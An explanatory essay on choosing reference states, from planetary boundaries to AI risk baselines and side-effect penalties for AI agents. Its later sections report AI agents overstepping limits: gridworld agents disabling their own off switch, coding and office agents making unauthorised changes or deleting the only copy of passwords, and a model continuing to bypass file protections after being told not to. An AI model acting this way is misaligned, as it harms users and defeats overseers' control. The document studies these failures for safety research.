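Unlike Nordhaus and colleagues, who think the limits are too strict, some conservation scientists think they permit too much. Montoya, Donohue and Pimm (2018), in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity*, warn that a "safe operating space" creates a moral hazard because people will feel free to use it up. They add that the idea encourages a false belief that human actions were once harmless. When Polynesians reached Hawaii, they wiped out so many species that the *global* extinction rate for those decades would have looked exceptional.

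Montoya and colleagues give an example from European forestry. Advisers recommended thinning the woods and planting hardier trees to keep forests from reaching a tipping point in timber production. The advice endangered old-growth forest, veteran trees and the many species that live on slow-growing native trees.

They also object that Rockström, in a talk, cited the Newfoundland cod as "a very precise tipping point" in 1989. They answer that the stock had been declining since the huge catches of the 1960s, and that people had long overfished there and elsewhere. They add that nothing happened to the whole planet in 1989.

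Rockström, Richardson and Steffen replied online in November 2017 and then in a letter to the same journal in 2018. They mainly argued that the critics had confused a planetary boundary with a tipping point. The 2015 paper explicitly distinguishes the two, and the framework assumes no global tipping point for living things. The defenders are right by the published definition.

The confusion is understandable, though. In 2012, Rockström denied claiming planetary tipping points for land, water and species, but said on the same page that all the boundary definitions start from "identifying non-linear change/tipping points". The defenders had compared the tipping point to a cliff and the boundary to "the fence near the cliff". In their rejoinder, *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary*, Montoya, Donohue and Pimm quoted this comparison and found it entertaining but unhelpful.

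The image of a fence near a cliff works for the ice sheets, where there is evidence of a threshold. It is much less clear what threshold a limit on extinctions would be near. Defenders can still say that losing species makes ecosystems less able to recover, and that the damage grows with the losses. That is a good reason to want fewer extinctions, but it gives no particular reason to set the limit at ten per million species a year instead of five or twenty. Nordhaus and colleagues calculate that at ten, the world would lose about 0.1% of its species in a century and take 138,000 years to lose three quarters of them.

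On moral hazard, the defenders reply that any numerical target can be treated as an allowance. Montoya and colleagues praise the international target of protecting 17% of the land, but governments could also relax once they reach it. The defenders add that the world crossed the ozone limit in the late 1980s, came back within it by phasing out the chemicals responsible, and did not start using them again.

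Ozone is a favourable example, because that treaty aimed to get rid of the chemicals and left nobody a quota to fill. A limit set above current use is more likely to tempt people to use the rest. In 2009 people consumed 2,600 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year and the limit was 4,000. That seemed to allow them to use half as much again, but anyone who planned to do so would have been relying on a first guess at the limit. Other researchers argued that the limit had already been crossed, and since 2023 the framework has used a different measure of fresh water, which shows that it has.

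Rockström, Richardson and Steffen (2018) replied in *A doubly frustrating exchange*, where they complained of personal attacks and referred the critics to the 2015 paper, which defines every control variable in a table. In *Science Advances*, Pimm, Davies and Gittleman have since called the "ever-changing iterations" of the biodiversity boundary misleading and harmful to conservation.

### Does coming first make a state good?

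Nordhaus and colleagues suspect that the framework's real aim is to preserve the Holocene for its own sake. Some evidence for this comes from the supplement to the 2009 paper, where Rockström and colleagues wrote that "preservation of the Creation" comes very close to their own assumption of sustaining a desired Holocene state.

Social scientists have made the same charge in more general terms. The geographer Noel Castree sees Rockström's work as moving from what *is* to what *ought* to be. Robinson and Maggs worry that researchers' value judgements are passing as scientific fact. For Biermann and Kim, the practical consequence is that power shifts from politicians to experts. Politicians have to weigh a target against other needs, but if the number is a boundary that exists in nature, experts find it and politicians only have to obey.

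Defenders of the boundaries have presented them both as fixed and as a matter of choice, and only the second view can be defended. Nordhaus and colleagues quote the defenders as calling the boundaries "non-negotiable". But the defenders also acknowledged in 2009 that choosing the boundaries involves a value judgement, and Rockström added in 2012 that a society more willing to take risks could choose 550 ppm of carbon dioxide instead of 350.

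That still leaves the preference for the Holocene itself. In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the *reversal test* for examining such preferences. If someone thinks that raising a quantity would make things worse, and that lowering it would too, they believe the quantity is already about as good as it can be, and they owe us an explanation of why. Without one, we should suspect *status quo bias*, a preference for a state merely because it already exists.

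The framework uses 280 ppm as its baseline for carbon dioxide and treats levels far above that as dangerous. Levels far below it would be bad too. In the last ice age the air held roughly 190 ppm, and ice covered much of North America and northern Europe. A defender of 280 ppm therefore has to explain why that level is the right baseline.

There is a decent reason to keep the climate near its Holocene state. People have built farms, harbours and cities to suit a particular rainfall and sea level, and a large change in either direction would ruin much of that investment. Bostrom and Ord accept transition costs as a legitimate answer to the charge of status quo bias. The charge fails on this boundary because the answer doesn't depend on the Holocene having come first.

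However, most of today's harbours and cities date from the 20th century, when carbon dioxide was already well above 280 ppm. If what matters is the fit between the climate and what people have built, the best reference might be the air of 1950, at a little over 310 ppm, and it would rise as people rebuilt. The argument therefore supports a slowly moving reference, although it seemed to defend a fixed one. A fixed *limit* needs a different justification, such as the estimate that the Antarctic ice sheet becomes unstable somewhere between 350 and 500 ppm, because that threshold doesn't depend on what people have built.

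For nitrogen, by contrast, the Holocene baseline is far from the best value, because returning to it, with no synthetic fertiliser at all, would cause mass hunger. The framework doesn't treat it as the best value either, since even its strictest nitrogen limit allowed 35 million tonnes a year. It uses the Holocene only as the zero point for measuring change in nitrogen.

The test also applies to the critics, because the Holocene is no longer the status quo. Someone who opposes any cut in today's fertiliser use but also doesn't want a large increase believes that the present amount happens to be about right, and needs to explain why.

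### What people chose and what came with it

The objection relies heavily on the changes being deliberate. When people change something on purpose and do well as a result, that is some evidence that the change was good for them. But much of what the planetary boundaries measure is a by-product that nobody wanted.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the people who made a change would still want it if they could get the same benefit without it. Farmers want the larger harvest, but not the dead zone at the mouth of the river. People who burn coal want heat and electricity, and would lose nothing they value if the carbon dioxide vanished.

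| What people chose | What came with it | What the boundary measures |
|---|---|---|
| Heat and power from coal, oil and gas | A warmer climate and more acidic seawater | The side effect |
| Refrigerants and spray cans | A thinner ozone layer | The side effect |
| Larger harvests from fertiliser | Polluted groundwater and dead zones | The choice: nitrogen taken from the air |
| Fields in place of forest | Lost species and released carbon | The choice: forest still standing |

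The benefits of an activity do not make its side effects desirable. Nordhaus and colleagues are right that the net benefit of fossil fuels so far has been immense, but that benefit comes from the energy. It gives nobody a reason to prefer air with 426 ppm of carbon dioxide, and it is a reason to tolerate such air only until people can get the energy another way. People dealt with ozone depletion by replacing the chemicals used in refrigerators, without giving up refrigeration.

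Whether a change was deliberate doesn't determine whether it was good. Extra carbon dioxide has made plants grow faster, an accidental effect that is partly welcome. Many deliberate changes were good only for the people who made them. The objection also leaves out which people chose the changes. Colonists, for example, cleared forests without the consent of the people they drove out.

People can also become answerable for a side effect once they know about it. Nobody in 1850 decided to warm the planet, but someone who builds a coal plant today knows roughly what it will do to the air and accepts it. Although the warming is still unwanted, it has become part of a decision that the builder can be asked to justify.

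The last column of the table matters most when setting a limit. A limit on a side effect leaves people free to get the same benefit another way, but a limit on the chosen activity restricts the benefit along with the harm. The practical objection is therefore much stronger against the nitrogen and land limits than against the carbon dioxide limit. The nitrogen limit applies to what goes into fertiliser because that is easier to add up worldwide than what runs off the fields. If it applied to the runoff, a farmer who wasted less nitrogen could grow as much food as before and still meet the limit.

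## Choosing a reference state for AI risk

A safety target for AI has no Holocene behind it, but anyone who proposes a reference state can put it to the same questions. No published work seems to do this for AI, so these five tests adapt the case that defenders of the Holocene make:

- Did people live in this state for a long time?
- Did it support what they value?
- Was it stable?
- Did anyone measure it?
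- Is it still within reach?

A state can fail the last test and still be useful to measure from, as the Holocene level of carbon dioxide is.

The table lists the five main candidate reference states for AI alongside the Holocene. The last candidate, an absolute level of risk such as one death per million people a year, does not refer to any past state.

| Reference state | Lived in for long | Supported what people value | Stable | Measured | Still within reach |
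|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Holocene | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly indirectly | Only in part |
| The world before modern AI | Yes | Yes | Partly, since other risks kept changing | Poorly for rare harms | Only as a comparison |
| Human performance at the same task | Yes, for old tasks | Mostly | Fairly | Rarely well | Yes, while people keep practising |
| The developer's earlier model | No | Too early to say | Yes, if the developer keeps a copy | Often, on the developer's own tests | Yes, if the developer keeps a copy |
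| The best system in use | No | Too early to say | No | Unevenly | Until a better one arrives |
| An absolute level of risk | Does not apply | Depends on the level | Yes | The level is exact, but the risk is often a guess | Depends on the level |

None of the AI candidates passes all five tests. People have long experience with the older ones but few good measurements of them. The earlier model is the easiest to measure, but it is too new to show that people can live with it.

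### The world before modern AI

People lived without language models until a few years ago, so this candidate easily passes the first two tests. It does less well on stability. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, objects that threats evolve over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose ransomware gangs double their attacks in 2027 because a police unit has closed. An evaluator who compared 2027 with 2023 would wrongly attribute the extra losses to AI.

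One fix is to compare 2027 with an imagined 2027 without AI. This removes the police unit from the calculation, but the reference state becomes one that never existed, like the forest that would stand today if nobody had cleared any of it.

The date also needs care. According to the Forum's survey of safety frameworks, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk, before counting any safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so January and December of that year are rather different reference states.

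A reference state without AI is also hard to measure. Earth scientists can drill an ice core to find out what was in the air 5,000 years ago, but researchers have no equivalent for the cybercrime of 2023. The estimate that Anterola and colleagues adopted for cybercrime without AI has a tenfold range. For a single task, researchers can get closer with an experiment that compares people using a model with people who have only a search engine. This comparison gets harder each year because more of the people in the search-engine group will have learned the subject from a chatbot.

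But the biggest difference from the Holocene is that this reference state contains no modern AI. The Holocene contained carbon dioxide, forests and nitrogen, in amounts that varied a little, and researchers could also study warmer periods before it. The pre-AI world shows that people could live without the technology, but not how much of it is safe.

The planetary boundary for synthetic chemicals has the same difficulty. These chemicals did not exist in the pre-industrial Holocene, so a limit on their quantity would have to be either zero, which would ban them, or a number from some other source. Richardson and colleagues instead limited the share of synthetic chemicals that companies release without adequate safety testing, and set that limit at zero. A similar rule for AI would forbid the release of models without adequate testing. People would still have to decide what counts as adequate,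 and for that they would need one of the other reference states.

Two things carry over from the way scientists use the Holocene, and the first is a known background rate. Before modern AI, people already died on the roads, received the wrong medicine and lost money to fraud. Where people counted these harms, the records show the usual level and how much it varied. If fraud losses normally rise or fall by 10% from one year to the next, a 2% rise after a model's release is little evidence that the model increased fraud. Some harms have no such record. The Forum calls the risks from AI systems acting on their own "entirely novel".

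The other is a margin for uncertainty. The carbon dioxide limit sits at the cautious end of its danger zone, and developers following the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are supposed to leave a similar margin. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain that the code's margin has to cover improvements to a model after its assessment, tests that miss some of its capabilities, and safeguards that people get around. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on a test that may read 10 points too low, and later improvements may add 5 points. The limit should then be 65, before any allowance for weak safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often leave the margin out.

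### A technology that people want

A target that allowed no departure from the pre-AI world would rule out the benefits of AI along with the harms. Nordhaus and colleagues raised the same objection to the nitrogen limit. It applies with more force to AI because developers train large language models deliberately, whereas carbon dioxide is a by-product.

As with nitrogen, the complaint is much weaker when the target limits harm rather than use. For example, a rule that fraud may cost people no more than it did in 2023 would not restrict any honest use of AI.

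Also, as with fertiliser, a deliberate choice can have unintended effects. A developer chooses to train a larger model and finds out afterwards what it can do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a basic difference from older engineering, where engineers write a specification first and then build the system to meet it. So the argument that people chose AI for its benefits applies only to the abilities they wanted, not to the unintended ones found in testing.

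Unfortunately, developers can't easily remove a model's harmful uses and keep its beneficial ones. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the biological knowledge that helps a model find new drugs could also help somebody make a weapon.

Capability thresholds resemble the nitrogen limit in that they measure the thing people want, because it is easier to measure than the damage. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these thresholds use ability as a proxy for risk and often neglect outside factors, such as who the likely attackers are. One important difference from the nitrogen limit is that crossing a capability threshold usually doesn't rule out a release. The developer can still provide the benefit, but later or at greater expense.

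### Which human?

Human performance at the same task seems like an attractive compromise because it changes slowly, and people have long lived with it and broadly accept its failures.

The United Nations chose human driving as the reference state for self-driving vehicles. Under the January 2026 draft regulation, an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). UN News (2026) reported that the rules adopted in June keep the comparison with a competent human driver.

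A competent and careful driver is a stricter standard than the average driver, but a harder one to check. Crash statistics include people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so someone has to construct this baseline by deciding which crashes a careful driver would have avoided.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the rules require a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, rather than a single performance figure. Manufacturers must also run audited safety management systems and keep monitoring vehicles on the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which follows vehicle regulation, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts rely on these requirements more than on pass/fail tests. That is sensible for a technology with so many possible situations, but it allows two manufacturers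 to have different careful drivers in mind.

AI researchers have the same problem and less experience with it. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from model evaluations and concluded that the methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and models. A claim that a model beats experts would mean little if the baseline came from five students who each had twenty minutes and no internet access.

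*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, tries to fix this. It asks developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, what qualifications they had, how the developer recruited them and what resources they could use. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible, and provide another reference point.

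Sometimes nobody ever checked the human process. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes long-standing systems that people have "deemed safe by convention". Lee and colleagues describe one such case, a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who normally score each bid for a public contract. No bid has a correct score, so the researchers measured how consistent the two reviewers were with each other. On 200 synthetic bids, inconsistency averaged 3.0% between two people and 2.8% between a person and the model. The researchers concluded that the new process was at least as reliable as the old one.

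This is weak evidence of safety, because two reviewers who share a prejudice against small firms will agree with each other. Also, if the percentages count bids, a difference of 0.2 points on 200 bids is less than half a bid. The researchers also checked the result against a 5% ceiling, but this was looser than the human baseline, so a process with 4% inconsistency would have passed despite doing worse than two people.

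A self-driving van is safe enough if it drives as well as a careful person, but matching human performance is a cause for alarm when the ability is dangerous. A model that can design a pathogen as well as a trained virologist is alarming because there are few such virologists, they needed years of training, and most of them would refuse to help a stranger make a weapon. The relevant comparison for misuse is with what an attacker could do *without* the model, so the reference state is again the pre-AI world.

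### At least as safe as what already runs

The most convenient reference is a developer's earlier model, because the developer can run it and the new model on exactly the same tasks. Lee and colleagues give an example of the usual argument: two earlier versions have been used safely for over a year, the update does at least as well on their safety benchmarks, and so the update is safe too.

The last step can fail when the update is more capable. In OpenAI's tests, just over a fifth as many attempts got past Astra's safeguards as got past GPT-5.6 Sol's, but Astra was also more dangerous if misused. If each successful attempt could do more than about five times as much damage, the risk would have risen despite the better safeguards.

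Rail regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, and they are strict about which ones count. The European rule goes by the French initials GAMAB or GAME, "globally at least as good" or "equivalent". In France, a 2017 decree applies it to metros, trams and similar systems. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the French state's transport safety service, explains how to choose the reference system:

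- It must have run for at least two years without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety defect.
- It must be the same kind of system, so a new tram needs a tram as its reference and a metro needs a metro.
- It must do a comparable job under comparable conditions.
- It should be in France or, failing that, in a country with equivalent safety rules.

Engineers must also identify every difference between the reference system's standards and today's standards, and either remove or justify each one. A new system cannot open merely because it is as safe as a reference system with a poor safety record.

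This reference is supposed to move as practice improves. Within each project it stays fixed, because the applicable standards freeze at an early stage of the safety file. The engineers know what they have to meet, and the next project starts from newer standards. A company that compares its model with the riskiest one on the market also uses a moving reference, but any careless competitor can lower it.

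The word "globally" can allow a weakness in one part of a tram if another part makes up for it. But the guide forbids two kinds of trade-off, and both matter for AI.

Engineers are not allowed to count the lives that a new tram saves by getting people out of their cars. Cars are so much more dangerous that trams could otherwise become steadily less safe and still appear to improve safety. The same rule would stop a developer from defending an unreliable medical chatbot by arguing that its users would otherwise have trusted a web forum. The rule seems too harsh where people have nothing better, but it prevents the worst alternative from becoming the standard.

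Engineers also may not offset a higher risk of derailment, collision or fire with fewer accidents to individual pedestrians. For AI, this would mean that lives saved by better diagnosis could not offset a higher chance of an engineered pandemic. It is better to keep the two separate because a hospital might count the lives it saves to within 20%, while an estimate of pandemic risk could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Supporters of cost-benefit analysis will object that a life counts the same either way. That is fair in principle, but in practice the combined total would mostly reflect the error in the pandemic estimate.

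STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) extends the rule to driverless road transport. The reference for a driverless shuttle must normally be another driverless shuttle, again with two years of service, whereas the UN approach uses a person. If no comparable system exists, the operator can carry out a specific safety study instead. Every route also needs its own analysis, because traffic differs from street to street.

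Few AI models could serve as a reference under these conditions. Developers often replace a model within months, and people use the same model to write poems and to run servers, so "comparable conditions" are hard to establish. Under the French rules, most frontier models would count as innovations, and their developers would have to analyse the risks directly.

### A level tied to no past state

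Other industries state in numbers how much risk they accept. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen at most once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

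The aviation figure was derived from an old accident rate and has not been updated since, although these levels look independent of any past state. Planes used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that a plane had about a hundred possible failures of this severity and divided the risk among them, which gave one in a billion per flight hour for each.

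*Minimum endogenous mortality*, one of the rail methods that Global Railway Review describes, works in a similar way. It starts from the death rate of older children, the age group least likely to die, and allows a new technical system to add only a small fraction to that rate. This is probably the closest thing in engineering to a Holocene baseline, because it measures an artificial risk against a natural one that people have always lived with.

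An absolute level has the advantage that no competitor can lower it by behaving badly, but it is hard to show that a system meets it. As a rule of thumb, if a test produces no failures, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below three divided by the length of the test. To show a rate below one failure in a billion hours by testing alone, an airline would need three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of flying. Aviation engineers instead test the parts and calculate how they fail together. Nobody can yet do the same for a language model, and Ziosi and colleagues add that there are no relevant historical data on people losing control of an AI system.

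Developers can fall back on a *risk matrix*, a grid that combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. The EU code accepts entries as loose as "unlikely" and "high". *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014) pointed out, for the railways, that the people who use such grids choose the values along the edges. A developer that defines "unlikely" therefore largely decides whether its own model passes. In aviation, a public regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures, and companies have to meet it.

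### One fleet and three verdicts

Suppose a company's automated delivery vans drive 200 million kilometres a year in one city. The company wants to install a new version of the driving software, with which the vans have 6 serious crashes per 100 million kilometres. All the numbers here are invented.

| Reference | Serious crashes per 100 million km | Verdict on the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Average human driver | 10 | Release it |
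| Competent and careful human driver | 5 | Do not release it |
| Previous version | 4 | Do not release it |
| Absolute ceiling of 15 crashes a year for the whole fleet | 7.5 at the present size | Release it, but stop growing at 250 million km |

The company could truthfully announce that its new vans are 40% safer than human drivers, even though, as its critics could point out, the new vans are 50% more dangerous than the ones they replace.

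Now suppose the company wants the new version because it can drive in snow, when the old vans had to stay parked. Each year it drives 150 million kilometres on clear roads, with 4 crashes per 100 million, and 50 million in snow, with 12 crashes per 100 million. That makes 6 crashes in each condition, or 12 a year in total. The new version is exactly as safe as the old one on clear roads, and its overall crash rate is higher only because it also drives in snow. The old version provides no reference for snow, so the company has to find another, perhaps the crash rate of careful people who drive in snow.

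The margin for uncertainty also matters here. If the figure of 6 came from a trial of 50 million kilometres with 3 serious crashes, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 17. All four references lie within that range, so the trial would not be enough to support any of the verdicts. The company would need to test for much longer, or release the new software to a small part of the fleet first and count the serious crashes.

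A different problem with the ceiling is that it could block growth that reduces crashes. If the fleet grew to 300 million kilometres, it would have 18 crashes a year and break the limit. But if the extra 100 million kilometres replaced trips by average human drivers, the vans would cause 6 crashes where people would have caused 10. If cheap vans instead led people to order things they would otherwise have done without, all 6 crashes would be new, and the ceiling would rightly prevent them. Before the city enforces the ceiling, someone should find out which trips the extra vans would replace.

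## Choosing a reference state for an AI agent's side effects

A designer can build a reference state into a single AI agent, a program that acts on its surroundings to achieve a goal, so that the agent loses points for changing things it didn't need to change. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argues for this on the grounds that our surroundings already suit us fairly well, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good.

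Most of the early work concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An agent that earns reward only for reaching a door has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. The designer could add a penalty for changing the room, but would then have to choose which state of the room to measure changes against.

### A price on change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward at every step:

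total reward = r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

- t is the number of the step.
- sₜ is the state of the surroundings at that step, and aₜ is the agent's action.
- r is the reward for the task itself.
- sₜ₊₁ is the state one step later, after the action.
- s′ₜ₊₁ is the reference state for the same moment (papers in this field call it the "baseline").
- d is the distance between the two states.
- β is the weight, the number of points that one unit of distance costs.

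The formula penalizes change but sets no limit on it, so the agent will still cause a change if the task's reward is large enough. Suppose the penalty is 10 points for breaking a vase and 10 points for breaking some eggs. If walking round the vase loses the agent only 2 points, it walks round. If making an omelette earns 50 points, it breaks the eggs, which a strict ban on irreversible changes would have forbidden.

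### Sushi and vases

The obvious reference is the *starting state*, the agent's surroundings when it began. This reference is fixed, so it causes problems when anything other than the agent changes those surroundings. In one example from Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent crosses the room on an unrelated errand. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, and the agent is penalized. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt, so a rule meant to prevent interference gives it a reason to interfere with the customer's meal.

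A second choice is *inaction*, the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves the dish alone. Like the imagined 2027 without AI, this reference accounts for changes from other causes, but nobody can observe it.

Using what would have happened without the agent as the reference state creates a different problem, because it can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the reference state. The agent is penalized for that departure at every step, and it can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

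The reward of 50 and the length of 20 steps come from the original test. This example also assumes that the agent removes the vase at step 2, loses 2 points for each step away from the reference, and that a vase put back on the belt breaks at step 6.

| Reference state | The vase stays safe | The agent puts the vase back and it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| If the agent had never acted | 50 − 19 × 2 = 12 | 50 − 4 × 2 = 42 |
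| If the agent had not taken its latest action | 50 − 2 = 48 | 50 − 2 − 2 = 46 |

With the inaction reference, the agent earns 30 points more by destroying the vase it has just rescued.

The second row uses *stepwise inaction*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*. At each step, it compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step. The agent is penalized once for removing the vase and would be penalized again for putting it back, so it leaves the vase in the safe place.

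Stepwise inaction is a moving reference because it includes the effects of everything the agent did earlier. If the agent broke a vase ten steps ago, the reference now includes the broken vase, much as the baseline in Pauly's account comes to include the missing fish. Unlike in Pauly's account, the agent was penalized when the vase broke, and that penalty stays in its total.

But the agent can escape the penalty when the harm is delayed. If it moves a vase from a shelf to a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later. When the vase later breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the reference state also contains a broken vase. The remedy is to simulate and compare two futures, one after the agent acts and one after it does nothing, with the agent idle from then on in both. This works only if the agent can predict how its surroundings will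 change.

Doing nothing can also be a bad standard. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee all over the seats seems harmless. Deleting a few files would seem harmless too if the agent were running a hospital's computers and they would fail without it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions a proposal by Kosoy to measure performance against that of an agent that always hands the decision to a person. That is a better standard for the car, provided a person is ready to take the wheel.

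### Testing the references on small boards

Krakovna and colleagues tested the three references in *gridworlds*, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. They trained each agent for 10,000 rounds and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. They scored the desired behaviour as 1 and the bad behaviour as 0, using a measure hidden from the agent. They also tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the best, so a score of 0 doesn't just mean that they chose a poor β.

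On a third board, a box blocked the agent's way. On the shortest route, the agent pushed the box into a corner, where it would get stuck permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushed it aside.

The table gives results for one version of *relative reachability*, a distance measure that averages how much harder each possible state has become to reach.

| Board | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
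|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | Near 1 | 0 | Near 1 |
| Box | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

On the first two boards, a penalty with the wrong reference state was worse than no penalty. An agent without a penalty usually left the sushi alone because it had nothing to gain by touching it.

How distance from the reference state is measured matters too. A simpler measure, based only on how hard it is to get back to the reference state, failed on the box board with all three references. Any push made that return impossible, so both routes received the maximum penalty. This measure also gives breaking a hundred vases no larger a penalty than breaking one. A version of relative reachability that penalized only irreversible losses passed the vase test even with the inaction reference, because lifting a vase off a belt is reversible and therefore not penalized.

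The researchers built these boards to expose particular faults. The results show that the faults can happen and why, but not how often they would happen in an office or a factory.

### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner and colleagues measured distance by what the agent could still achieve. They gave it a set of extra goals besides its task, and charged it for any action that changed how well it could pursue them:

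penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect for extra goal i after taking action a in state s, ∅ means doing nothing, and Σ adds up the differences over all the goals. The method is called *attainable utility preservation*. Five random extra goals were enough. The idea is that a broken machine gets in the way of many goals, probably including the one the designer forgot to specify.

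The agent behaved well on all five boards when it used stepwise inaction and simulated futures. When its reference was the starting state, it blocked a pallet on its way to a worker and disabled its own off switch. When its reference was inaction, it failed only on a board like the vase example, where it undid its own rescue.

The off switch illustrates a delayed effect, because it shuts the agent down unless the agent disables it within two steps. Suppose the only extra goal is to stay on, which earns one point per step, with each later point worth 0.996 times the one before. Staying on forever is then worth 250 points, so the penalty for disabling the switch should be about 250. But an agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch at the next, so the penalty for disabling it now, compared with that single idle step, is 1 point.

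Turner and colleagues also spelled out the assumption behind each reference. A designer who uses the starting state assumes the world began well arranged. One who uses inaction assumes the world's own processes will arrange it well, and one who uses stepwise inaction assumes those processes, including other people, keep adjusting to what the agent does. A designer who can't say which assumption holds in a workplace has no good basis for choosing among the three.

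This work is now mostly of historical interest, though parts of it are still used. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied the method to a much larger game, using a single extra goal, and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewarded agents for keeping future tasks possible. A review by Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found that important problems remained unsolved. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) included an extension of attainable utility preservation among five separate objectives for an agent. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) compare each proposed action with a designated cautious action, and acknowledge that choosing the cautious action is not easy in some settings.

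A penalty also needs a task to balance it, because an agent can avoid breaking anything by doing nothing useful. When *RLVP* (2026) trained agents on a penalty alone, success at the task fell to zero in every run.

### Agents with access to email

For agents built on language models, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly considered side effects in tests rather than in training. These tests tend to use a different reference, the starting state plus the changes the user has authorised.

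*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies this to 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of permitted changes, and any other change counts as damage. If a user asks an agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series and the agent cancels the whole series, the run fails this check even though the requested meeting was cancelled.

Across 11 models, agents made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that completed the task. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "the" email when two would fit. In those cases, the agent should have asked what the user meant. On the other tasks, agents made an unauthorised change in 4.1% of successful runs.

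The check uses a log of the agent's own actions. If a colleague moved a meeting, the check would not count the change against the agent, and the agent would gain nothing by preventing it. This solves the sushi problem without comparing the result to an imagined world. It works less well for delayed effects, because the log records the agent's actions but not their consequences.

Somebody also has to write the list, and the rate depends on how strict the list is. If only changes visible outside the organisation count, the rate falls from 15.2% to 7.6%. Three outside reviewers mostly agreed with the lists but could not reach a majority on some changes.

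In practice, users rarely write such a list. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested coding agents on pairs of requests that differed only in whether they stated what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code never overstepped when the request included this statement, but did so in 17.1% of cases when it was left out. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder, and it deletes the only copy of a set of passwords along with the rubbish.

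Asking the user first makes an agent less likely to overstep. OpenHands, which checks with the user before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for three products that ask less. In a smaller trial for *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a rule requiring confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% for three models, but it also lowered task completion by 13 to 17 percentage points.

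Sometimes inaction is the right reference. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, continued real coding sessions, partly so that models would be less likely to notice the test. In one of three set-ups, the user asks only "how" and "why" questions, so an agent should change nothing. Across all the set-ups, three recent models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Two of them stopped bypassing file protections after a written instruction not to, but the third, Kimi K3, continued, so stating the reference clearly does not always work.

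### What a tidy room can tell a robot

When nobody has listed the side effects to avoid, an agent may be able to infer some of them from its surroundings. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot in a room where Alice has been living and a vase stands unbroken. Alice could easily have knocked the vase over, so she probably took care not to, and the robot should take care too.

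Their algorithm simulates the past. For a given set of preferences, θ, it works out how someone with those preferences would probably have behaved, and how likely that behavior would be to leave the room in its present state, s₀. It looks for the θ that maximizes this probability, p(s₀ | θ). The robot then combines those preferences with its assigned task.

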